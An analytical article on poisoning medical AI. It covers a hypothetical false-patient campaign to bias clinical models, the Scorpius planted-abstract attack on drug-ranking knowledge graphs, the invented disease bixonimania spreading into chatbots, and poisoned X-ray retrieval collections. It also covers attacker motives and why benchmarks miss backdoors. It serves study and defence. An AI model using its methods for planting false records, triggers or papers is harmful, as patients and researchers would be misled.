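The most elaborate proposal for corrupting notes is a hypothetical attack from Abtahi and colleagues that involves no tampering with software. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to make appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months and give scripted medical histories. In their example, false patients from a particular demographic group describe unusual heart symptoms and play them down. AI scribes accurately record what these patients say, and the doctors sign the notes.

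The health system later trains its clinical models on the accumulated records. The false visits make up less than 0.1% of the data, but in the scenario they are enough to make the models underestimate heart disease in that group. The scribe may also be trained on its own past notes, which would reinforce the pattern. Abtahi and colleagues expect the attack to go undetected for more than a year, or forever, partly because privacy law makes it harder to compare patients' visits.

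They rate their confidence in the scenario as low and say it has no precedent. It is still worth examining because it would let an outsider corrupt a hospital's data without breaking into anything. Several of its assumptions look weak.

The number of false notes in the scenario is based on experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker in those experiments usually writes both the input and the answer, but someone posing as a patient controls only what they tell the doctor, who writes the assessment. A careful doctor would order heart tests, and the note would then teach a model to investigate such symptoms.

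But the false patients are healthy, so their tests would come back normal and the record would truthfully show no heart disease. A model that predicts diagnoses might learn from this that these symptoms are harmless. The scenario is more plausible for such a model than for one that recommends next steps.

Real patients with heart disease also play down their symptoms, and their notes record what happened to them. These notes would counteract the false ones, just as true statements about a drug counteract false ones in pre-training. An attacker could avoid this by using a phrase that real patients don't use, but the phrase would have to reach the training data unchanged.

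When a scribe drafts a note, it may shorten or rephrase what the patient said, although Abtahi and colleagues assume that scribes "faithfully transcribe" visits. A patient's dismissive remark could become "denies severe pain". This rephrasing might disable a trigger that depends on how a patient speaks, because clinical notes are usually neutral in tone. Liu and colleagues' backdoor stopped working when they rewrote emotional instructions in a neutral tone.

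The false visits matter only if the hospital trains a model on them. The Mayo Clinic experiment used 65,000 of 6.5 million notes, or 1%. If a hospital picked 1% of its notes at random, about five of 500 false visits would be included. If it trained a model on cardiology notes alone, most of the false visits might be included, and they would make up a larger share of the data. The attacker would have to guess a year or more in advance which notes the hospital will use.

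Recruiting 200 to 500 people at $100 to $400 each would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, though a summary table in the same paper puts the lower figure at $50,000. These figures apparently exclude doctors' fees and heart tests, which would add a great deal in the United States. The recruits would also have to keep quiet. If each has a 1% chance of telling someone who reports it, the chance that nobody gives the plan away is 13% with 200 recruits and less than 1% with 500.

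Attackers also have simpler options than paying patients. An employee who handles the training data could add 500 false notes directly and write the doctors' conclusions as well.

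## How could planted papers bias medical research?

An attacker who can't access a hospital's records may still be able to publish a paper. Nobody can read all the medical literature, so researchers use software to extract facts from it and to suggest drugs worth testing. A false paper can distort this software's results even if no language model trains on it.

### How software turns papers into a ranking of drugs

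A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between items, such as "drug treats disease". Scientists use these graphs to look for new uses of existing drugs. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built one from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers in Medline, a large index of biomedical literature. They then used an attack they call Scorpius to test how much a single false abstract could distort the graph.

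Software builds the graph in four steps:

1. It marks every drug, gene and disease in an abstract.
2. Where a sentence mentions two of them, it analyses the grammar and picks out the words that connect them.
3. It matches those words to a relation, such as "treats".
4. If papers give different relations for the same two items, it keeps the most common one.

The finished graph contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. It stores links but not doses, so it cannot record an 8-gram paracetamol limit. An attacker could instead try to make paracetamol look like a treatment for a disease it has no effect on.

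The fourth step makes well-known facts hard to change. If 200 papers report that paracetamol causes liver damage, one paper that presents it as a treatment is outvoted 200 to 1. But these drugs and diseases form more than 88 million possible pairs, and the literature connects only a small fraction of them. For any other pair, one false sentence decides the result because there are no others to outvote it.

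A second program uses the graph to estimate which other drugs might treat a disease. It gives each item and each relation a vector and adjusts the vectors until real links score higher than made-up ones. DistMult, one of three methods the team tried, calculates the score as

score = Σ uᵢrᵢvᵢ,

where u, r and v are the vectors of the drug, the relation and the disease. It multiplies the three numbers in each position and adds up the results. The program then ranks all the drugs by their scores for the disease.

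In a toy example, "treats" has the vector (1, 1) and the disease has the vector (2, 1). A false link between drug C and the disease makes the program raise C's score, for example by adding (2, 1) to C's vector.

| Drug | Vector | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 1st, then 2nd |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 2nd, then 3rd |
| C, before the false link | (1, 1) | 3 | 3rd |
| C, after the false link | (3, 2) | 8 | 1st |

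In practice, training adjusts all the vectors at once, and C's other links limit how far its vector can move. But an item in the team's graph has only about ten links on average, so one more can matter a lot.

### What one false abstract changed

Yang, Xu and colleagues first added false links directly, without planting a paper. Before the attack, 1.9% of the chosen drugs ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease. Adding one link between the drug and the disease raised that share to 64.3%, and 48.2% ranked first. Of the three ranking methods, ConvE was the least sensitive because its items share more of their parameters.

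An outsider can't normally add a link by hand, so the team tested whether extraction software would extract one from a false abstract. They took 2,000 drug–disease pairs that had no link and substituted the drug and disease names into real abstracts. Each of four extraction programs extracted the false relation for at least 30% of the pairs. The programs identify the relation a sentence states without checking whether it is true.

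Scorpius combines the two steps by selecting a false link that would raise the drug's rank without looking suspicious, then using language models to write an abstract that contains it. The link does not have to be between the drug and the disease. In one example, the aim is to promote pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, as a treatment for pterygium, a growth on the eye. The false abstract describes an experiment on artery disease in mice and claims that pregabalin blocks elastin, a protein. It never mentions the eye, so an eye specialist checking new papers on pterygium would not see it.

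Adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The attack targeted the 80 drugs mentioned most often in Medline, each paired with five randomly chosen diseases. A drug in the top 1,000 is already among the best-ranked 6%, so this result doesn't show that the attack can lift a drug from the bottom of the list.

Promoting a drug for every disease at once was much harder. The researchers measured a drug's overall importance in the graph with PageRank, which scores an item higher when important items link to it. A single abstract raised a drug's rank far less than a link added by hand did. When the team added several links by hand, the drugs kept rising until about the tenth link. Of the ten drugs that gained most, four reached the top ten with four links.

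The researchers ran the whole experiment on their own computers and mixed the false abstracts into the collection themselves, so they did not test whether a journal would have accepted one. But journals do sometimes accept absurd papers. Retraction Watch (2025) covered a case report in *Medicine* about a healthy man whose heart was in his abdomen. Critics believed that its images came from a satirical 2015 paper describing a condition of the same name. The journal retracted the report a week after that coverage, along with five others by some of the same authors.

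### Filters, preprints and rare drugs

The team's main defence was a filter that removes links that look implausible given the rest of the graph. At low and medium settings, the promoted drugs still rose substantially in the rankings. At the strictest setting they rose much less, but the filter also rejected many real links and made the rankings less useful. With about 60,000 items and ten links each, the graph has roughly 300,000 links. If a filter wrongly rejected just 1% of these, it would discard 3,000 real links to stop one false one. It would probably reject genuine discoveries most often, because they also fit poorly with what the graph already contains.

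The researchers also asked GPT-4 to identify false papers from their text. Even at its strict setting, GPT-4 missed 78.2% of them. Human evaluators also had trouble telling the false abstracts from real ones. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but an abstract that reports believable invented results may contain no sign that it is false. To detect the fabrication, a reader would need the data or a record that the experiment took place.

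Graphs built from preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, appeared more vulnerable to false abstracts. The team compared a graph built from a year of papers on the preprint server bioRxiv with a Medline graph cut down to the same size, 15,142 items. When the aim was to promote a drug for one disease, the preprint graph was easier to distort at all three filter settings. Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers. Another possible reason is that Medline covers many more years, so its items may have had more real links to limit the effect of false ones. The comparison covers only what happens after a false abstract gets in, so it doesn't measure how many peer reviewers would stop.

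The attack was less effective on larger and more varied graphs. The researchers used data from another medical graph to expand theirs to 120,000 items of ten types, and the attack still worked well at the low filter setting. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, probably because they have fewer real links. The 71.3% figure comes from common drugs, so it may understate what an attacker could do for an obscure product.

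### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, added an invented disease to the medical literature to test whether AI could tell it was fake. She called it bixonimania and described it as a discoloration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. She chose the name so that any doctor would recognise it as false, because "mania" is a psychiatric term. Her team put out two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

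| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

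The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), has a lead author whose name means "lying loser". It reports a randomised trial in "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery". It also describes light of 500 to 700 nanometres as blue, although those wavelengths range from green to red.

But most of these clues are in the body of the paper, so software that reads only abstracts, as the Scorpius team's graph builder did, would miss almost all of them. The abstract describes 50 participants, a control group and a statistically significant result, and doesn't mention that anyone is made up. Its clearest clue is a reference to skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI.

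In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's summary of a report in *Nature*. Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* adds that one AI tool said the condition affected one person in 90,000. The second preprint doesn't contain this figure, so the tool either took it from another planted text or made it up.

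In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview with Scientific American, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The chatbots would probably not have mentioned it to a patient with red eyelids who asked only one question.

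In the *Cureus* paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. They called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the preprint. The claim takes up one sentence, and none of the study's measurements depend on it, but it does support one of their arguments. They found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens, and the invented disease appeared to explain the link.

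Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because *Cureus* is a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but she offers no measurements from before and after the citation appeared. *Cureus* retracted the citing paper after 16 months. According to the newsletter aicentral, it did so after *Nature* made enquiries. The preprint server then withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content", 23 months after posting it.

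Straight Arrow News, also drawing on *Nature*, reports that as of March 2026 Perplexity still described the illness as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or fringe. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Google attributed the earlier answers to older models, and OpenAI said its current models give safer health information.

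A widely shared thread later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral points out, that number is OpenAI's estimate of the total number of health questions ChatGPT receives each day. None of these reports gives a count of people who received the false diagnosis.

### Did the disease arrive through training or live search?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the bixonimania experiment to show how text from the web gets into language models through training. She expected her posts to reach the training data through Common Crawl, but she also notes that chatbots use current information from the internet. A false page can reach an answer through training or through the chatbot's internet connection, and reports on the experiment often don't distinguish between the two.

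The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from live search. *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), in the Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. The first preprint appeared 13 days later, so only the blog posts could have supplied the answer. Training and releasing a new model normally takes months, whereas Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and could look up a page within days. The number of documents also suggests live search, because two blog posts and two preprints are far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant even a simple backdoor.

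The chatbots' answers may also have been guesses. Copilot's phrase "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" would fit almost any unfamiliar medical name in a user's question. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the planted text reached the model, because nobody could infer blue light from the word "bixonimania". But this evidence is convincing only if the question did not mention blue light.

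A few simple tests could have separated the two routes.

| Test | Result if live search was the source | Result if training was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with web search switched off | The model no longer describes the disease | The model still describes it |
| With search off, compare versions trained before and after the posts | Neither version describes it | Only the later version describes it |
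| Check the links that the chatbot gives | They lead to the planted pages | There may be no links |

Testers would also need to ask about a second invented disease that nobody has written about. If the model describes that one just as confidently, it is making up answers and the planted papers may be irrelevant.

These tests are difficult to run now because companies have replaced many of the chatbots of 2024, and models trained since April 2026 may have learned about bixonimania from news stories that call it a hoax. Researchers could still test older open-weight models offline. Finding the preprints in a copy of Common Crawl would show that a model could have trained on them, but not that they changed its answers.

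Later models may well have learned the disease through training. The preprints stayed online for almost two years, and the *Cureus* paper and other pages added mentions. Because the word was invented, there were no true statements about it to counter the false ones, as there are for the paracetamol limit. But the published answers don't establish that the models learned it through training.

### False reports in a retrieval collection

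Retrieval poisoning requires no training. A retrieval system typically turns the user's question and each document in its collection into vectors, then gives the model the few documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. For the attack to work, a false document must get into the collection, be close enough to the question to be among those few, and be used by the model in its answer.

In May 2026, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this on systems that retrieve medical images with their reports. Given a patient's X-ray, such a system finds similar X-rays and gives the model the radiologists' reports on them. The researchers planted 40 altered entries, less than 1% of each collection. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med, on five sets of X-rays and tissue images. The altered chest X-ray report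 in the previous section came from this study.

Unlike most earlier attacks, this one did not assume that the attacker knew which questions users would ask, but the attacker still needed a sample of the collection. The table shows GPT-4o's percentage accuracy on yes-or-no questions about two sets of chest X-rays.

| Documents given to the model | IU X-ray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 24.0 |
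| Clean collection | 89.6 | 37.8 |
| Collection poisoned by an earlier, text-only method | 83.9 | 41.0 |
| Collection poisoned by the new method | 77.9 | 36.8 |

On the first set, the attack led to about 12 more wrong answers per 100 questions. On the second, it made almost no difference. The figures for clean collections are averages over several search programs, while the poisoned ones come from a single program, so small gaps between them mean little. GPT-4o did better with a poisoned collection than with no documents, so a hospital that turned off retrieval for fear of poisoning would have reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

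These systems are vulnerable because they depend heavily on what they retrieve. When GPT-4o wrote reports on the first set of X-rays, it scored 8.3% for factual consistency without documents and 74.4% with a clean collection. However, the researchers observe that a model tends to reject or correct a document with an obvious medical error, because the error conflicts with what it learned in training. It more readily accepts doubtful findings, on which radiologists might disagree.

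A hospital controls who can add reports to its collection, so an attacker would probably need an employee's access. But almost anyone can post to the preprint servers that a research assistant searches. Bixonimania is probably an example of this, at least for the answers of April 2024. It was an easy case, because a search for an invented name finds only pages that mention it. A false paper on a common treatment would have to outrank thousands of real ones.

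### What could happen to a literature review

In a systematic review, researchers collect every study on a question and often combine the results into one estimate. Each study's result, y, usually counts in proportion to its precision:

combined result = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (standard error of study i)².

Suppose five genuine trials find that a drug has no effect on a ten-point pain scale, each with a standard error of 0.2 points. Someone plants a fake trial that reports a reduction of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.1. If a meta-analysis weights each trial by one divided by its squared standard error, each genuine trial gets a weight of 25 and the fake one gets 100. The combined estimate becomes a reduction of 0.36 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.49, so the ineffective drug appears to reduce pain.

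Many reviews use a method that allows for real differences between trials, which gives the outlier less weight. In this example, it would reduce the estimate to 0.15 points, with an interval that includes zero. An attacker could respond by reporting a smaller benefit or planting several trials that agree. These numbers are hypothetical, and none of the experiments above planted a trial in a systematic review.

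A careful reviewer would have excluded the bixonimania trial after reading its methods. The danger is greater when software selects the studies or extracts the numbers and nobody opens the full paper. Banchhor and colleagues' citation shows that a planted preprint can get past authors and peer reviewers. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI tools without reading the sources. Nobody has shown that such a tool produced the Banchhor citation, and people cited papers they hadn't read long before chatbots existed.

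Language models also invent references without an attacker. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which Walters and Wilder had two older models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then checked all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Checking that each reference exists would catch these, but not a planted preprint, which has a real page and a permanent identifier. Reviewers who have learned to look for missing papers may therefore be more likely to trust a paper they can find.

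### What could happen to hypotheses and drug searches

Scientists use knowledge graphs to generate hypotheses as well as to check them. A false link between a drug and a gene could suggest a mechanism that doesn't exist, and a language model could build a plausible explanation on it. The *Cureus* paper is a small example of a false mechanism in a real publication. It reported a link with screen time and then cited an invented disease that seemed to explain it. Such a citation could prompt further studies of blue light and eyelids, but there is no evidence that it did.

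In drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, Scorpius has shown only that rankings can change. Suppose a research group tests the ten highest-ranked drugs for a disease. If an attacker moves a worthless drug into the top ten, the group wastes a test on it, and the drug that falls to eleventh place goes untested. If that drug would have worked, patients lose a treatment without anyone finding out why.

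Laboratory tests would stop most worthless drugs, because a false abstract can't change how a drug acts on cells. Yang, Xu and colleagues still warn of substantial consequences for drug discovery and clinical studies. They cite real projects that have used graphs of this kind, including a search for treatments for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. They did not attack any of those systems. A company's scientists would also normally read the papers behind a promising link before the company paid for a trial.

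Patients would be at more direct risk if doctors acted on a claim before anyone had tested it. Doctors can prescribe an existing drug for a new purpose without waiting for a trial. The researchers give the example of a false paper that could make a drug more popular by claiming it treats Covid-19. They expect emerging diseases to attract this sort of attack because so many people are looking for treatments. A new disease also has few papers at first, so a false one would compete with few others. The researchers' experiments didn't account for when papers appeared, so they don't show how much easier an attack would be in the first months of an epidemic.

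## Has it happened outside the laboratory, and who would gain?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned or edited a medical AI model in use. The known demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT and the invented disease bixonimania, came from researchers and a security company. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight attack scenarios as "not documented incidents". *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentions no large health data breach publicly traced to a weakness specific to generative AI, although a breach exposes data rather than changing a model.

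Hospitals do disclose other AI incidents. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Weill Cornell Medicine disclosed improper use of patient information in radiology research (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). Both incidents involved misuse of patient data, not tampering with a model.

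### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Harm from AI advice often leaves no record that anyone outside the company can examine. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment and couldn't retrieve the conversation. They wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what the chatbot had told him.

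Nothing suggests that anyone had poisoned ChatGPT in this case. But proving that someone had would have required the evidence the doctors lacked and more: the answer itself, the exact version of the model, and some trace of the planted text.

A doctor's bad advice usually leaves an entry in the patient's chart, and a harmful drug can prompt an adverse-event report. But DeVerna and colleagues point out that only the company can see a conversation with its chatbot. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, only they can see the conversation. A patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect its answer with a late diagnosis. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that some kinds of harm are unlikely to enter incident databases.

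A simple calculation shows how much the silence tells us. If each attack has a probability d of becoming publicly known, the chance that n independent attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If each attack had a 2% chance of being discovered, ten attacks would all stay hidden 82% of the time, but 200 attacks would all stay hidden only 2% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread poisoning than against a few isolated attacks. The 2% is hypothetical, and if attacks are even harder to discover, the lack of reports is weaker evidence against both. It also isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist.

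### The nearest real cases

In three recent cases outside the laboratory, people tried to influence AI systems or the searches they rely on. None is a confirmed case of medical data poisoning.

| Case | Intent | Training or live search |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics' pages on stem-cell treatment | To attract customers, and probably to influence search rankings | Probably live search |
| Paid promotion in Chinese chatbots' answers | To make chatbots recommend a client's product | Mainly live search |
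| The "poison AI" protest movement | To make future models less useful | Training is the target, but the effect is unknown |

The stem-cell case is the most clearly medical. Researchers put 540 queries about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy to six chatbots, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The answers contained 5,025 links, of which 23.4%, or about two per answer, led to businesses that sell treatments. The share was 0.8% for Grok, 4% for Claude, 24% for ChatGPT, 28% for Gemini and 53% for Meta's Llama.

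Many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about what they could treat. Another 17.3% of the commercial links, or about 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism. The researchers hadn't asked about this therapy, and they believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

This suggests an intent to manipulate search engines, but not necessarily chatbots. The links also suggest that the chatbots found the pages through live search, although a count of links can't rule out that the pages were also in the training data. A link to a clinic also doesn't prove that the answer repeated the clinic's claims.

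The intent is much clearer in China, where companies sell "generative engine optimisation", the publishing of material designed to influence chatbots' answers. The state broadcaster CCTV exposed the trade in a programme on 15 March 2026. *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (陈, 2026) describes how a marketing insider invented a health wristband for the programme and had software publish false articles about it. Two hours later, a chatbot presented the wristband as real, repeated the claim that it used "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it for older users. After 11 false reviews and rankings had gone online over three days, two chatbots placed it near the top of their recommendations.

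The programme called this poisoning, but an answer that changes within two hours almost certainly comes from live search, not training. In 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, an expert at a Chinese research institute, also warns against treating training problems and live retrieval problems as the same thing.

The wristband was a test, but one provider in the trade claimed more than 200 clients in a single year, as 董 (2026) reports in *大模型被“投毒”之后，AI时代需要寻找责任的“锚点”*. 北京青年报 found that the business continued after the exposé. An industry representative told the newspaper that makers of health and physiotherapy products are especially keen buyers because their profit margins are high and their industry standards are immature.

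The third case is the only one openly aimed at training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to feed future models misleading or corrupted material to make them less useful. They aren't targeting medicine, and no public evidence appears to connect them with a wrong medical answer. Their plan resembles the untargeted attacks that Halder and colleagues studied. The damage from such attacks depends on what share of the training data is poisoned, so a small movement would struggle to make a large model noticeably worse.

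### Who might do it, and what it would cost

Possible attackers differ more in their access and alternatives than in how much they would have to spend. The table assesses plausible motives; it is not a list of known attackers.

| Attacker | Access needed | Likely cost | Possible gain | Cheaper way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller promoting a drug | Public websites or journals | Low for writing, higher for placing text | More sales | Advertising, or pages aimed at live search |
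| Insurer | A hospital's records or its software supplier | High, with severe legal risk | Fewer claims to pay | Stricter rules on what it covers |
| Insider | Training data or feedback that the job already provides | Mostly time and the risk of dismissal or prosecution | Revenge, money or favourable treatment | Changing a record directly, or selling data |
| Ideological group | Public websites | Low | Wider belief in its claims, or harm to a group it opposes | Social media |
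| State | A model supplier or public websites | High, but affordable | A hidden means of disrupting care | Ransomware or online propaganda |

The cost would hardly deter a drug seller. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that their false-patient scenario would cost no more than $200,000. For a drug with annual sales of $500 million, a 0.04% increase in sales would bring in that much. A far greater deterrent is that a company that altered medical records would risk prosecution and the loss of its business.

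Influencing live search also suits a seller better than poisoning does. Providers in China ask a chatbot about the client's brand before and after the work, and count the job as done when the brand appears. Someone who poisons pre-training data may wait months for a new model and then can't easily tell whether the planted text changed anything. Poisoning's main advantage is that its effect can remain after the original pages disappear.

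This cheaper route has already caused harm, even without AI. 陈 recalls Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with cancer who found a hospital near the top of Baidu's search results. He spent nearly 200,000 yuan there on a treatment that had already fallen out of use abroad, and died. His cancer was advanced, so better treatment might not have saved him. The case led to rules on paid search advertising.

An attack that biased triage, the process of deciding who needs care most urgently, would save an insurer money only if patients received less care overall or had moved to another insurer by the time they became seriously ill. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that an insurer could use such an attack to reduce claims, but missed heart disease can lead to emergency treatment that costs more than an early diagnosis, and the insurer may have to pay for it.

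Insiders have the easiest access, and Abtahi and colleagues treat them as the main threat. In one of their scenarios, someone submits false feedback to software that schedules operating rooms, and the software learns to favour particular surgeons or facilities. The personal gain is clearer here than in most of the other scenarios, and the favouritism could pass for efficient scheduling. However, an employee who wants to harm one patient can do so more reliably by changing that patient's record than by tampering with a model.

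Poisoning might appeal to an ideological group because a false claim about vaccines would seem to come from a neutral source and would reach people who never read the group's posts. But the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues produced only a 4.8% rise in harmful content, which is a small effect for a group that wants to change public opinion. Such a group can already reach millions of people through social media and see the response at once.

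A state has the most plausible reason to accept high costs and long delays. In the supply-chain scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker inserts 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples while a supplier is training a model that 50 to 200 institutions will use. A state could leave a backdoor inactive for years and use it in a crisis, but it would still have to get the trigger into the right patients' records at the right time. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays, disrupts hospitals without this difficulty, but everyone notices it immediately. Poisoning is more attractive to an attacker who wants the damage to look like ordinary error.

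Prompt injection may also be enough for an attacker who wants to mislead particular patients. It requires no training, and it worked in nearly all of the simulated conversations in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### How strong is the broadest threat analysis?

Abtahi and colleagues published their analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. They based the eight scenarios on a review of 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 and ran no attacks of their own. The paper is useful mainly because it connects technical attacks with the people and systems in a hospital that could make them possible.

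They also rate their confidence in each scenario. None of the eight is rated "high", which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. Five are rated "medium", meaning that similar studies in related fields support them. These are the scenarios on tampering with X-ray software, feedback, scheduling, federated learning and a supplier's model. The three rated "low" are the false patients, the allocation of donor organs, and the rationing of intensive care in a crisis. In the organ scenario, an insider alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 past transplant records to favour certain centres or patients.

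The paper's abstract applies its two main figures (100 to 500 poisoned examples and a success rate of at least 60%) to "health care AI systems", but most of the experiments behind them used general benchmarks. For example, the figures for language models in "clinical documentation and diagnosis" come from fine-tuning on standard language datasets, and those for medical imaging come mainly from everyday pictures, with some medical images.

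The 60% is also a share of inputs that contain the trigger, not of all patients. If the trigger appeared in 1% of patients' records and the attack worked on 60% of those, it would affect 0.6% of patients.

The selection of studies probably also favours successful attacks. The team gave priority to work that reported reproducible poisoning with measured results, assumed realistic access, or tested types of model used in health care. This is a reasonable way to find out what attackers can do, but it can't show how often attempts fail, because researchers are less likely to publish failed attacks.

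The detection times have even less evidence behind them. The team derived them from expert judgement, and they vary within the paper. Detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months according to the abstract, 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems according to a later passage, and often 12 to 24 months or more according to the conclusion. No hospital has published a real detection time to compare them with.

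The team acknowledges most of these limits and cautions that the 100-to-500 range may not apply to models with more than 100 billion weights. Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) are much less cautious in *Veneno digital*, a newspaper article. They write that the evidence categorically refutes the idea that large amounts of clean data dilute false data. That is too strong, because Souly and colleagues found a near-constant number of poisoned documents only for simple backdoors.

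### Is poisoning worse than ordinary error?

On current evidence, ordinary error almost certainly does more harm today than deliberate tampering. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI model rated 20.6% to 26.3% of them high-risk, depending on the country. The problems included unsafe advice on medication and doses, missing warnings, and failure to refer people to a doctor. When the model also saw what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

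These ratings measure risk, not injuries, and no clinician checked them. The users were paid volunteers, and a single unsafe reply put a whole conversation in the high-risk group. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 reports of actual harm from ordinary use, although an association doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

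It is unclear whether this problem is shrinking. Nan (2026) argues in *Generative AI and health misinformation* that older studies may overstate some risks because of newer safeguards. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, so the rise doesn't prove that the models became less safe.

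Poisoning is alarming even if it is rare. An attacker can aim at one drug or one group of patients, whereas ordinary errors are scattered, and a single compromised supplier could spread the same fault to many hospitals. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that in November 2025, a cybersecurity group representing more than 400 health organisations named model poisoning as a threat that requires dedicated plans.

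Suppose one health conversation in 1,000 concerns the maximum dose of paracetamol, and a poisoned chatbot gives 8 grams in 90% of those. The attack would affect 0.09% of health conversations, whereas the AI judge rated more than 20% high-risk without any attack. But if the chatbot handled 10 million health conversations a day, it would give the same dangerous dose in 9,000 of them.

An error on that scale would probably be noticed quickly. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to use a trigger, choose a rarer drug or target a smaller group, and each of these reduces the number of people harmed. The exception is a slight preference for one of several acceptable drugs, which could stay hidden while still affecting many patients. That fault would also be the most profitable for a seller and among the least dangerous for each patient.

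## How can a poisoned medical model be detected?

Before a hospital adopts a model, it can look up the model's scores on medical exam questions. Researchers often also measure the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Both tests average over a wide range of material, so an attack on one topic hardly changes the results.

### Why exams and language tests miss targeted tampering

In experiments on all three kinds of tampering, the tampered models did about as well as untampered ones on most broad tests. Alber and colleagues poisoned their models in pre-training, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on harmful advice, and both Han and colleagues and Mao and colleagues edited theirs.

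Exam scores can miss poisoning largely because the exams are long. On one of the exams in the fine-tuning study, the models scored about 80% with a standard error of 1.1 points, which implies roughly 1,300 questions. An attacker could spoil about 14 answers before the score fell by one standard error, and even a drop of that size would look like chance. Perplexity is no more useful, because a paracetamol dose of "8 grams" is as fluent as "4 grams" and the test text may never mention the drug.

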